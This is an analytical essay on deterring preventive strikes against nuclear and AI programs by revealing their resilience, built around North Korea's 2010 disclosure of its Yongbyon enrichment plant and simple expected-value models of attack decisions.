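# Revealing Resilience to Deter Attacks on Nuclear and AI Programs

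## Denial, resilience and the targets of a strike

Revealing resilience can deter an attack on a strategic program, such as an effort to build nuclear weapons or very capable AI. The program's owner shows potential attackers that a strike would fail because the program has spare, hidden or well-protected sites, or can rebuild what it loses. In November 2010, North Korea showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant that nobody outside the country had detected. A common interpretation is that the government meant to deter an attack in this way, though it never stated its motive.

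### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading someone that the costs and risks of an act outweigh its benefits. The usual division of deterrence into two kinds goes back to Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes deterrence by punishment as threatening costs far greater than anything the aggressor stands to gain, and deterrence by denial as preparing to frustrate the attack itself. For example, a state practices denial by moving its aircraft into mountain tunnels, and punishment by threatening to bomb the attacker's oil terminals in return. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* applies the same division to troop deployments, with the ability to reinforce quickly signaling denial and extra strike forces signaling punishment.

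Both kinds fit into one calculation. According to Schaub (2009), the adversary compares the expected value of defying a threat with the expected value of complying. Denial lowers the benefits of defiance and punishment raises its costs. For a strike on a program, the comparison can take a very simple form. Let D be the harm that the attacker expects if it leaves the program alone, p the share of that harm that a strike would remove, and C everything the strike would cost, retaliation included. The attacker gains by striking when

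pD > C

Punishment raises C and denial lowers p. In a made-up example, D is 100, p is 0.7 and C is 40. The strike removes 70 units of harm, which is more than C, so it is worthwhile for the attacker. If the defender then reveals a second site and p drops to 0.3, the strike removes only 30 units and is no longer worthwhile. But revealing the site can also raise D. If it convinces the attacker that the program is 50% more dangerous than it had thought, D rises to 150, the strike removes 45 units, and it is worthwhile again. The formula leaves out a good deal, including leaders' misjudgments of p, but much of the argument over revealing resilience is about whether p falls faster than D rises.

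Most of the attacks at issue would be preventive, meaning that they would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. For example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but never did so (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A preemptive attack comes when the attacker believes that the rival is about to strike, as when an air force bombs enemy planes on the runway because it has seen crews arming them. Writers often confuse the two terms, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper cited above, uses "preemptive" for a strike on an unfinished AI project. The difference matters because a government considering a preventive attack can wait another month, gather intelligence and react to whatever the defender shows it, while a government that expects missiles within the hour has no time to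 do so.

Making a nuclear arsenal more resilient lowers p and also raises C, because weapons that survive a first strike, known as a second-strike force, can be used to retaliate. Centrifuges and computer chips can't be used to retaliate, so protecting them provides only denial, and their owner needs other means of punishing an attacker.

### Five sources of resilience

A program is resilient if it can keep going, or recover quickly, after an attack. Resilience can come from hardening, dispersal, redundancy, concealment or reconstitution, which cause different problems for an attacker.

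Hardening protects a target physically, with concrete, rock or depth. It forces the attacker to use better weapons, or more of them, against each target, so it helps less as the attacker's weapons improve, even if the target stays the same. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker needs 25 warheads to be 90 percent sure of destroying one silo at the 1985 rate, and one warhead at the 2017 rate.

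Dispersal means spreading the work over many places, and redundancy means having more capacity than the work requires. The US Department of Defense's *Space Domain Mission Assurance* (2015), a white paper on keeping satellite services running in wartime, uses the Global Positioning System to illustrate dispersal, which it calls "distribution". No single satellite or ground station is essential, so each loss reduces accuracy somewhat, and an attacker faces many fairly cheap targets. Dispersal without redundancy can backfire. If a program spreads ten indispensable steps over ten sites, an attacker can stop the work by hitting whichever site is easiest. Redundancy also needs dispersal, because a single bomb can destroy the spares along with the originals if they stand in the same hall. A program with both is much harder to stop. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying any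 one site, and any one of five separate sites could carry on the work alone. If the five strikes succeed or fail independently, the attacker's chance of stopping the program is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

Concealment leaves the attacker without an aim point. According to the US Department of Defense, the attacker then either spares a target it would have hit had it known what and where the target was, or wastes effort on something unimportant. An attacker that suspects hidden sites also cannot tell how much a strike has achieved. But concealment can fail all at once, when a defector talks or a sensor improves. During the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding harder, though they grant that finding mobile forces remains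 a major challenge.

Reconstitution is rebuilding, measured by how long a program takes to regain its earlier capability. It makes a successful strike less valuable, though it doesn't protect anything from the bombs. An attacker that delays a program by only six months has to be ready to strike again. The US Department of Defense separates reconstitution from resilience because new satellites come from outside the system under attack, but it also notes that one can substitute for the other, since the faster an owner can replace a capability, the less damage the original needs to withstand. The distinction hardly matters to a government deciding whether to strike, because both let the program resume sooner.

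### Why a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor

The explosive material in a nuclear weapon is usually plutonium, which reactors can produce, or enriched uranium. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor often contains about 3.5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher share.

Most enrichment now takes place in gas centrifuges, which Wood, Glaser and Kemp describe in Physics Today (2008). A centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier molecules press harder toward the wall, so the gas nearer the center contains slightly more uranium-235, and the machine draws that portion off. Because one machine achieves little, engineers connect many in a cascade, in series to reach a higher enrichment level and in parallel to get more product. Even with first-generation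 machines, 30 to 40 stages in series are enough for weapons-grade uranium. An operator can also feed the low-enriched product of a fuel plant back through the same machines and begin turning it into bomb material within days.

Seeing a centrifuge plant reveals very little about its owner's intentions. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, calculated that each year the plant he saw could make up to two tonnes of reactor fuel material or, with its cascades rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

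A reactor must release its heat, through a cooling tower or into a river, where an infrared camera can detect it. The small reactor that North Korea was building in 2010 was designed to produce 100 megawatts of heat. A typical centrifuge plant, according to the Physics Today figures, uses about 160 watts per square meter, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen or canteen. At that rate, the two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon, which Hecker's group estimated at 50 meters by 12 to 15 meters each, would draw about 0.2 megawatts. Infrared imaging cannot distinguish such a plant from its surroundings, and the building can look like any other factory. The plant also leaks little gas, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure. The gas that does escape cannot be detected from more than a few kilometers away, so a searcher has to know roughly where the plant is before looking for it.

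Older enrichment plants could not be hidden this way. The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enclosed 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, according to R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly all states could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. This matters for rebuilding after a strike as well as for concealment, since a state that can build its own centrifuges can replace them. The need for special materials still limits how many a state can build. Hecker listed high-strength steel and aluminum, ring magnets, frequency converters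 and bearings among the things North Korea would need to build more.

### What an attacker of an AI program would aim at

An AI model stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation that, for the most capable models, uses huge numbers of specialized chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. The chips, together with the data centers and power that serve them, are called compute.

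Compute is the bulky part of an AI program and the obvious target for a missile. An attacker can also attack it indirectly, and Hendrycks and colleagues list cyberattacks on the systems that cool the chips, on nearby power plants, and on the software that handles faulty chips. They expect satellites to spot a national AI project in a desert compound easily, so such a project is more like Oak Ridge than Kemp's cafeteria in how easily it can be found.

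Weights are different because they are a file, which the owner can easily copy and store in distant places. Destroying one copy may therefore achieve nothing. Stealing the weights helps the thief but doesn't set back the owner's program. To cause a setback, an attacker would do better to corrupt the weights unnoticed, or to tamper with the training data and software so that the finished model performs poorly. Developers might never detect the sabotage because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs have unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong. A backup doesn't help much if it was made after the damage.

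Scientists and engineers are another target because they have the knowledge needed to rebuild. Intelligence services can track them, or recruit or blackmail an insider to tamper with the program. The last target is the factories that make the chips, which are outside the program. Damage there may not slow a data center that is already running, but it would limit how quickly the owner could replace one. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, so this part of many programs' resilience depends on territory outside their own country's control.

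Hendrycks and colleagues propose to build deterrence on these weak points. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states refrain from bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any such bid, by covert tampering if possible and by missiles if all else fails. This reverses the roles described so far, since the potential saboteur is now trying to deter the builder of the program.

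### What the owner chooses to show

An owner can open its program to outsiders for two reasons. Reassuring disclosure is meant to convince them that the owner is not building what they fear, which lowers D in the formula, while discouraging disclosure is meant to show that they could not stop the program, which lowers p. One visit can do both. When Hecker remarked that the world would worry about bomb fuel, a North Korean official replied that anyone could see from the control-room monitors that the cascades were set up for low enrichment. Hecker still worried that another plant, as large or larger and set up for bomb material, existed elsewhere, and that outsiders would struggle to find it, since they had missed this one in the middle of a known nuclear site. Inspectors or instruments in the hall could easily check the official's claim, but they could not show whether there was another plant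 elsewhere.

A threatened state has three options. It can reveal its resilience, so that the attacker sees a strike would fail. It can build resilience but hide it, because an attacker can target any site it reveals. Or it can stay vulnerable on purpose, so that rivals who know they could stop the program later feel no need to stop it now. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the last option for AI, and warn that even rumors of hardened data centers could alarm a rival.

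Their disagreement is about how attackers behave. It depends partly on whether an attacker would believe what it saw, knowing that the owner has every reason to exaggerate, and whether the owner could show enough to be convincing without revealing where to aim. An attacker that learns a strike will be harder next year might give up the idea, or it might strike this year. Leaving a program vulnerable to sabotage may calm a nervous rival, but it also exposes the program to a rival that was deterred only by the difficulty of an attack.

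## North Korea shows its centrifuge plant in 2010

### The visit

Siegfried Hecker, who had directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, went to North Korea in November 2010 with two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. It was his seventh trip to the country and his fourth to the Yongbyon nuclear complex. He had asked to see the enrichment technology that North Korea had announced to the UN Security Council in September 2009. On each of his earlier trips to the country, officials had denied that it enriched uranium.

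North Korean officials may have planned the disclosure in stages. A week earlier they had taken Jack Pritchard, president of the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) in Washington, to the construction site of a small reactor at Yongbyon. His delegation had not expected the stop, according to KEI's *North Korea Reveals Uranium Enrichment Facility and Light Water Reactor* (2012). On 12 November a senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker and his colleagues that they would be the first to see the enrichment plant.

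The official began by complaining that North Korea had once agreed to give up its gas-graphite reactors in return for light-water reactors, which never came. Light-water reactors are better for making electricity and worse for making bomb plutonium. The country had therefore decided to build one itself and make the fuel. The visitors then saw a pit about seven meters deep, where workers had built the first meter of a containment building meant to stand 40 meters high. The engineers hoped to run the reactor in 2012, which Hecker thought much too optimistic.

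The enrichment plant was in a building that Hecker had last entered in February 2008, when it held machinery for making fuel rods. Now polished granite steps led up to a control room with windows over two long halls. Hecker had expected a few small cascades but saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. He wrote that the control room would have fitted into a modern American plant, while the controls elsewhere at Yongbyon looked like American equipment from the 1950s or Soviet equipment from the 1980s.

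Hecker's guides hurried the group past the monitors, answered questions only when pressed, and allowed photographs only in front of the guest house, according to *Hinge Points*, an archive of Hecker's trips kept by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The chief process engineer told the visitors at the start that his team had not wanted to show them the plant, but that their superiors had told them to. The disclosure was therefore deliberate, though the engineers did not explain what their superiors hoped to gain.

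The next day, Hecker sent the main figures to Stephen Bosworth and Sung Kim, two American diplomats who handled North Korea, and promised to keep the enrichment plant out of the news until he had briefed them (Hecker, 2010, *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit*). He finished his full report on 20 November, and three days later he and Carlin briefed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton.

### The figures and what Hecker could check

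The chief process engineer claimed that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 kilograms of separative work units a year. A separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting of isotopes a plant does, which is different from how much uranium comes out. To divide F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, a plant must do this much work:

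SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. The engineer put the share in the waste at 0.27 percent, and natural uranium contains about 0.71 percent. With those values, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent for reactor fuel takes about 4.6 SWU, and a kilogram enriched to 90 percent for bombs takes about 200. The claimed capacity would yield about 1.7 tonnes of the reactor-fuel uranium or 40 kilograms of the bomb uranium a year, close to Hecker's upper figures of 2 tonnes and 40 kilograms. The new reactor would hold four tonnes of fuel, so the plant could supply the first load in about two years.

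The other numbers are plausible too. Hecker saw three lines of paired centrifuges running the length of each 50-meter hall. If each hall held 1,000 machines, their centers were about 30 centimeters apart, which leaves room for casings he estimated to be 20 centimeters wide. The claimed capacity comes to 4 SWU per machine. The arms control analyst Joshua Pollack (2010), in *North Korea's Mixed Messages*, noted that the German design behind Pakistan's second-generation centrifuge, the P-2, could reach 5 SWU, but said the North Korean figure might be exaggeration or wishful thinking. Iran's older machines reached about 1 SWU each. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, judged that North Korea appeared to have copied the P-2 and, if its statements to Hecker were accurate, had achieved more than Iran in less time.

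Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. The officials insisted that they were, and what he saw was consistent with a partly or fully working plant. They did not show him where they made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need, and gave no concrete answers about how they made the rotors and bearings. They claimed to have made every component in North Korea. Hecker did not believe them, because he knew of no evidence that the country could produce the necessary steel and aluminum alloys.

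### Why one plant implied others

The centrifuges could not have been in that building for long. Hecker had seen it full of other machinery in February 2008, and North Korea did not expel the international inspectors and the American technical team until after its rocket launch in April 2009. The engineers said construction began that April and finished a few days before the visit, about nineteen months later.

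Nineteen months is very little time for a country starting from nothing. Iran had needed about 20 years to procure, build and operate cascades of that size. Besides obtaining the materials, engineers have to learn to make a whole cascade run smoothly. In *What I Found in North Korea*, published in Foreign Affairs, Hecker (2010) called the claimed schedule "not credible". He thought North Korea had most likely built the equipment and operated it for years at another location, then moved it to Yongbyon. Minute traces of highly enriched uranium on aluminum tubes and production records that North Korea gave the United States in 2008 were also evidence of earlier enrichment.

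Nobody outside the country had publicly identified that earlier site, and outsiders had also missed the new plant at Yongbyon, where satellites were already imaging the reactor's construction. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, said he hadn't known about the plant, according to *U.S. Calls North Korea's Nuclear Revelation a 'Publicity Stunt'* (Radia, 2010). Specialists had underestimated the program. In October 2010 Albright and Brannan concluded that North Korea could build at least a pilot plant, but doubted that the evidence pointed to one with 3,000 centrifuges. Hecker had expected no more than a research facility. These misses supported his worry about a second plant elsewhere.

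The short schedule and the uranium traces are strong evidence that North Korea had once enriched uranium at an undisclosed site, but weaker evidence that such a site was still running in November 2010. If North Korea had moved its only centrifuges to Yongbyon, the old site would have been empty, and an attacker could have destroyed the country's whole enrichment capacity by bombing one building. If it had copied a working plant, the original was probably still in use. Hecker described a move in Foreign Affairs, but later that month Hecker (2010) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that North Korea had probably tested the cascades elsewhere and then duplicated them. In both articles he wrote that a hidden plant probably existed.

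Other countries had done something similar. Henderson, an energy specialist at the Washington Institute, recalled that Pakistan had built reserve cascades in tunnels and at a second location west of Islamabad, and that Iran had been secretly building a second plant near Qom until its discovery in 2009. But North Korea still had to import important materials and parts, so Hecker doubted that it could add plants at will and thought large-scale production of bomb uranium unlikely at that time.

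### Competing explanations

Under the deterrent interpretation, North Korea wanted foreign governments to follow this reasoning and conclude that they could not destroy the program by bombing it. That is an inference from the effect of the visit. In Hecker's accounts, no North Korean official spoke of an attack on the plant or claimed to have another plant, and Hecker did not suggest this motive himself. He was puzzled that North Korea had got so far, and wrote that its motivation was "even more difficult" to understand. News reports that month offered other explanations, mainly bargaining and the leadership succession.

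Hecker came closest to the deterrent interpretation in his Bulletin article. He wrote that North Korea wanted the world to know about its centrifuges, and that he and his colleagues were credible messengers. He added that the government surely knew nobody would believe the 2009 starting date, so it might have been hinting that it had another route to bomb fuel besides plutonium. But that hint would be about how many bombs North Korea could make, and it would discourage a strike on the plant only if foreigners also concluded that the bombs, or the means of making them, would survive.

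The hosts' statements to their visitors don't settle whether the tour was meant to deter an attack. They said that the work had started in 2009, in this building, and anyone who believed them would have had no reason to suspect another plant. A government that wanted to advertise spare capacity would be unlikely to say this unless it expected not to be believed. The hosts also said that North Korea had made every component itself, which fits the deterrent interpretation better because it implies that the country could rebuild after a strike. But a government might also say this out of pride or to protect its foreign suppliers.

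Another explanation is that North Korea wanted a respectable reason to enrich uranium. Its old reactors ran on natural uranium, so it had no civilian use for enrichment until it announced the light-water reactor. In Stanford Magazine's *What Does North Korea Really Want?* (2011), Hecker said the government wanted nuclear electricity, wanted to show it could produce it, and needed a cover for an enrichment program it had been running for years. He thought the wish for nuclear electricity was genuine because North Korea had been seeking light-water reactors since 1985.

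He also thought that this plant would probably make reactor fuel, because it would have made little sense to build a bomb-fuel plant at a previously inspected site, put a conspicuous blue roof on it and invite foreigners in. But Gates did not believe that the plant was part of a peaceful energy program, according to a November 2010 Associated Press report, *U.S. Says North Korea's Nuke Claim Is Provocative, But Not a Surprise*.

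Later events support Gates's view of what the plant was for, at least after its first few years. North Korea expanded it in 2013 and 2014, although the reactor was still unfinished in 2021, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). The same analysis estimated that the plant could have produced about 540 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by the end of 2020, but no inspector has measured its actual output. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that a light-water reactor at Yongbyon has been operating since April 2026, according to UA.News' *North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment plant* (2026). A decade of enrichment without a finished reactor makes fuel a poor explanation for the plant, but it is compatible with Hecker's idea that the reactor was a cover.

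There is direct evidence that North Korea also hoped to bargain. It had left the six-party talks on its nuclear program with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea after the UN condemned its 2009 rocket launch. At Yongbyon, the senior official said his country was willing to return to the talks but could not wait for an agreement. A Foreign Ministry official suggested that Washington begin by reaffirming an October 2000 joint statement in which both governments disavowed hostile intent toward each other. Lewis told Stanford Magazine that the ministry had not ruled out letting monitors in and hoped that engagement would follow. Hecker concluded in Foreign Affairs that the revelation was part of a calculated plan to improve the country's diplomatic position. The plant also added an issue to any negotiations, because North Korea could now insist on keeping centrifuges for its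 reactor even if it agreed to "denuclearization".

The display did little to bring about talks quickly. Hecker and Carlin (2011) found in *North Korea in 2011* that North Korea had agreed to return to talks in a stronger bargaining position, but that Washington and Seoul were still reluctant to negotiate because the secret enrichment program had deceived them. This doesn't count against the explanation that the display was a bargaining move, since such moves can fail.

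Pollack thought that North Korea had built the plant at Yongbyon to exhibit it. He pointed to the new three-story guest house there and read the whole arrangement as an invitation to see that sanctions weren't working. His explanation holds whether North Korea made the parts or smuggled them in, since sanctions had failed to stop it either way. It also overlaps with the deterrent explanation, because a country that has obtained the parts for 2,000 centrifuges despite sanctions may be able to do so again after a strike, though perhaps slowly.

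There is less evidence that the leadership succession motivated the revelation. Kim Jong Il was ill and preparing to hand power to his young son, and O'Rourke (2010), writing for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported speculation that the revelation might strengthen the government during the transfer. The reactor was certainly a prestige project, with a target date that coincided with the centenary of Kim Il Sung's birth. But a hurried tour for three American scholars was an indirect way to impress North Koreans.

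The officials who ordered the tour may have had several of these motives. The evidence is strongest for justifying enrichment and improving North Korea's bargaining position, because the hosts argued for the reactor and talked about negotiations. Hecker (2010), in *Return trip to North Korea*, a set of slides for a talk in Washington, noted that the North Koreans had a specific message for each of his earlier visits. Their stated message on this visit concerned electricity and American hostility.

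### Washington's response and the risk of attack

The State Department treated the display mainly as a diplomatic provocation. Its spokesman, P.J. Crowley, called it a "publicity stunt" and said that the United States would not reward bad behavior. He also said that the display provided valuable information, which officials would compare with what they already knew. Bosworth, who was in Seoul to consult the South Korean government, told reporters that it was neither a crisis nor a surprise. *North Korean Enrichment Would Violate Commitments, U.S. Says* (Kaufman, 2010) reported that the White House press secretary reminded North Korea of its obligations and of the sanctions it had brought on itself. Nothing in these remarks suggests that the display made Washington less inclined to carry out a strike it had been considering.

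A strike was unattractive anyway. Hecker estimated that North Korea had 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to eight primitive bombs. It could also do terrible damage to Seoul with artillery alone. It had shown that year that it was willing to use force. In March, according to an international investigation, a North Korean torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors, and on 23 November North Korean artillery bombarded a South Korean island and killed two marines, as Radio Free Asia's *Uranium Enrichment 'Long Suspected'* recorded.

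In the report he finished three days before the bombardment, Hecker wrote that a military attack was "out of the question". He gave no calculation to support this judgment and did not connect it with hidden plants. He also called tighter sanctions a dead end and recommended engagement that would encourage North Korea to pursue nuclear electricity instead of the bomb. In Foreign Affairs that December, he proposed more specific terms, under which North Korea would make no more bombs, no better bombs and no nuclear exports, and the United States would seriously address North Korea's insecurity.

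Under the formula from the previous section, an attacker gains by striking if pD > C. Suppose an attacker cared only about enrichment and, after reading Hecker, saw an 80 percent chance of a hidden plant as large as the visible one. Destroying the Yongbyon plant would remove half of the capacity if the hidden plant existed and all of it if not, which averages to 60 percent. So the display could have lowered p considerably for such an attacker. But the United States also had to worry about retaliation against Seoul and about the plutonium bombs, which would survive the destruction of a centrifuge hall, so C was very high whatever the attacker believed about enrichment.

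The display probably raised D a little. Gates said that the plant could allow North Korea to build "a number" of additional weapons. Hecker worried more about exports of bomb material or centrifuge technology, but he judged that the revelation did not fundamentally change the security calculus, since one more bomb's worth of uranium a year added little to the existing threat. No attack followed, but none seemed likely beforehand, so the case is weak evidence that revealing resilience prevents attacks. It does show that a government that already has other strong deterrents can reveal an unexpected nuclear plant without provoking a strike.

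### Later displays and the search for more plants

North Korea did not show another enrichment plant until September 2024, when state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Il's son and successor, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges, without giving the plant's location or capacity. In *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the pictures appeared to show Kangson, a site near Pyongyang that it had publicly identified in 2018. Nine more pictures, published in January 2025, appeared to show the Yongbyon plant that Hecker had visited. North Korea therefore did eventually have a second plant, as Hecker had suspected, but the photographs don't show whether Kangson was already enriching uranium in 2010.

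Photographs reveal more than their publisher may intend. World Politics Review's *North Korea's Nuclear Reveal Is Aimed at Washington* (2024) noted that the photographs North Korea released in September 2024 would give foreign intelligence agencies a lot of information. For example, ABC News' *What to know about North Korea's unveiling of its uranium enrichment facility* reported that the centrifuges came up to Kim's shoulders, which makes them shorter than the 1.8-meter machines Hecker described in 2010. Experts cited in the same article thought Kim had probably visited one of the two plants outsiders already knew about, and that he was unlikely to show off a hidden one.

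In June 2026 Kim toured a newly opened plant. State media again withheld the location but said the plant used more sophisticated technology, and Kim claimed that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. ABC News' *North Korea unveils another nuclear plant* (2026) pointed out that outsiders have virtually no way to verify this. Kwon (2026) reported in *North Korea unveils suspected enrichment facility* that South Korean authorities thought the plant was most likely a new building at Yongbyon but did not rule out Kusong, in the northwest, or another undisclosed site.

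North Korea can show the machines without revealing their location, which demonstrates its capacity without giving an attacker an obvious target. That would suit a government trying to deter by denial, but Kim spoke of expanding the nuclear arsenal "at an exponential rate" against ferocious enemies, which is closer to deterrence by punishment. Hong Min, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Lendon, Bae and Ripley (2026) that the pictures deliberately presented a finished factory at work and gave the impression of a shift to mass production. Their article, *Kim Jong Un inspects new nuclear plant, plans 'exponential' weapons production ramp-up*, also cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 90. With an arsenal of that size, North Korea's ability to deter an attack depends even less on the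 survival of its centrifuges than it did in 2010. Kwon interpreted the display as an attempt by Kim to reinforce North Korea's claim to be a nuclear-armed state before a possible visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

Outsiders spotted the new building at Yongbyon before Kim's tour, but they had not spotted the centrifuge plant there before North Korea showed it in 2010. The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. In March 2026 it reported that the new building resembled the Kangson plant in its dimensions, power supply and cooling capacity, and that workers were probably fitting out the inside. On 18 November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that North Korea had also begun extending the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea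 is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

Watching a known complex is easier than finding a plant elsewhere, and published counts of North Korea's enrichment plants still differ. The IAEA's March report listed at least two active plants, at Yongbyon and Kangson. South Korea's unification minister had said in September 2025 that there were four, all running every day. If he was right, destroying only the two plants the IAEA listed would leave two others running.

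## The case for showing that an attack would fail

An attack on a strategic program usually only delays it. Bombs can destroy centrifuges or data centers, but the owner can build more if it still has the knowledge, money and will. A government considering an attack therefore weighs the delay it expects against all the downsides of attacking. Resilience shortens the delay, but a government that doesn't know about the resilience won't take it into account. The main argument for revealing resilience is therefore that a secret spare plant can't discourage an attack, even though it may save the program after one.

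### When an attack pays

Counting the benefit in years of delay makes the earlier formula, pD > C, easier to apply. Let q be the chance that a strike stops the program, R the number of years the owner would then need to rebuild, and v the value to the attacker of one year's delay. The expected delay is q × R, and the attacker gains by striking when

v × q × R > C

Suppose rebuilding takes 3 years, and the attacker gains 1 unit from each year of delay but loses 1.5 units by attacking. The attack is worthwhile if the expected delay is more than 1.5 years. If the program has one known site, which the attacker has a 0.9 chance of destroying, the expected delay is 2.7 years, so the attack is clearly worthwhile.

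Now suppose the owner adds two more sites, and any one of the three can keep the program running, so the attacker has to destroy them all. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the attacker's chance of destroying all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The expected delay is 2.19 years, so the attack is still worthwhile. But if the attacker has only a 0.5 chance of finding the third site, its chance of destroying all three is halved. The expected delay drops to 1.09 years, which is too short to justify the attack.

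| Sites | Chance of stopping the program | Expected delay | Gain or loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known site | 0.90 | 2.70 years | +1.20 |
| Three known sites | 0.73 | 2.19 years | +0.69 |
| Two known sites and one with a 0.5 chance of being found | 0.36 | 1.09 years | −0.41 |

Spare sites therefore help little if the attacker knows where all of them are. With these numbers, the owner would need seven known sites to make the attack not worthwhile. A single site with an even chance of staying hidden would be enough, since the expected delay would be 1.35 years. Known sites help more if each one raises the cost of the attack, which the example leaves out. If every extra site added 0.4 units, an attack on three known sites would cost 2.3 units and would no longer be worthwhile.

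The ability to rebuild quickly can also make an attack not worthwhile. With one known site, this happens once the owner can rebuild in less than 20 months. A state can advertise this ability without revealing the location of a spare plant. North Korea's claim to have made all its own centrifuge parts could have signaled this ability, if an attacker had believed it.

The example also shows how secrecy can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the third site exists. It thinks it has a 0.81 chance of stopping the program, expects 2.43 years of delay, and strikes. The program continues at the third site, so the attacker loses 1.5 units and gains nothing, while the owner loses two sites.

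With these numbers, the attacker would give up the attack if it thought the third site was at least 70 percent likely to exist. A vague hint might not persuade it, but convincing evidence will lead it to start looking for the site. And if the evidence made the program seem dangerous enough to raise the value of a year's delay from 1 unit to 1.4, the attack would be worthwhile again.

### What the independence assumption hides

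Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the outcomes at the different sites are independent. In practice, sites often share weaknesses. If all three known sites have the same type of roof, a bomb that penetrates one will probably penetrate the rest. In the extreme case, where all three survive or fall together, the attacker has a 0.9 chance of stopping the program and expects 2.7 years of delay, just as it would with one site.

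Hidden sites can share a weakness too. Suppose the owner hides all three sites, and the attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding each. If the attacker has to find them separately, the expected delay is only about 0.27 years. But if one defector knows all three addresses and has a 0.5 chance of talking, the expected delay is 1.09 years, the same as if the owner had hidden only one site.

A state that assumes its spare sites would fail independently will overestimate its resilience, and revealing those sites may not convince a careful attacker that an attack would fail. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers designed to fail separately so that customers can keep working if one zone goes down. According to *Datacenters Are America's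 National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Engineers had planned for events such as a broken transformer or a flood, which rarely affect two zones on the same day, but an attacker deliberately hits several.

### Why denial may work better than a threat

A state could also try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Karl Mueller of RAND compares retaliation with denial, which he describes as making an attack "appear unlikely to succeed", so his definition includes what the attacker believes. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is about attacks meant to stop a rival from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mueller defines AGI as AI that can do a broad range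 of important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can also improve itself. His measures for denial include interceptors and spare capacity in allied countries, as well as the familiar kinds of resilience.

An attacker may doubt that the owner would carry out a threat, especially if retaliation could start a larger war, but it has less reason to doubt defenses that already exist. Denial can also discourage an attacker that expects to remain anonymous, such as a government planning to secretly corrupt a training run. That government may not worry much about retaliation, but it still has to consider whether the sabotage would work. Mueller adds that a state losing the AI race might accept an exchange that damaged both sides' AI programs if the leader lost more. A threat to retaliate in kind wouldn't deter such a state, but resilience would reduce the leader's losses in the exchange.

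The two approaches can also support each other. Mueller thinks that American and Chinese nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. One of these attacks might cripple a fragile program, but an attacker facing a resilient one has to choose between a small attack that achieves little and a large one that could bring severe retaliation. Resilience therefore makes a successful attack riskier for the attacker, as well as reducing the delay an attack would cause.

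Finally, resilience is less likely to frighten a rival than a threat of punishment is. Most resilience measures, such as burying a data center, can't be used to attack anyone, while the missiles needed to threaten punishment could also be used to strike first. The rival may still worry about what the protected program will produce.

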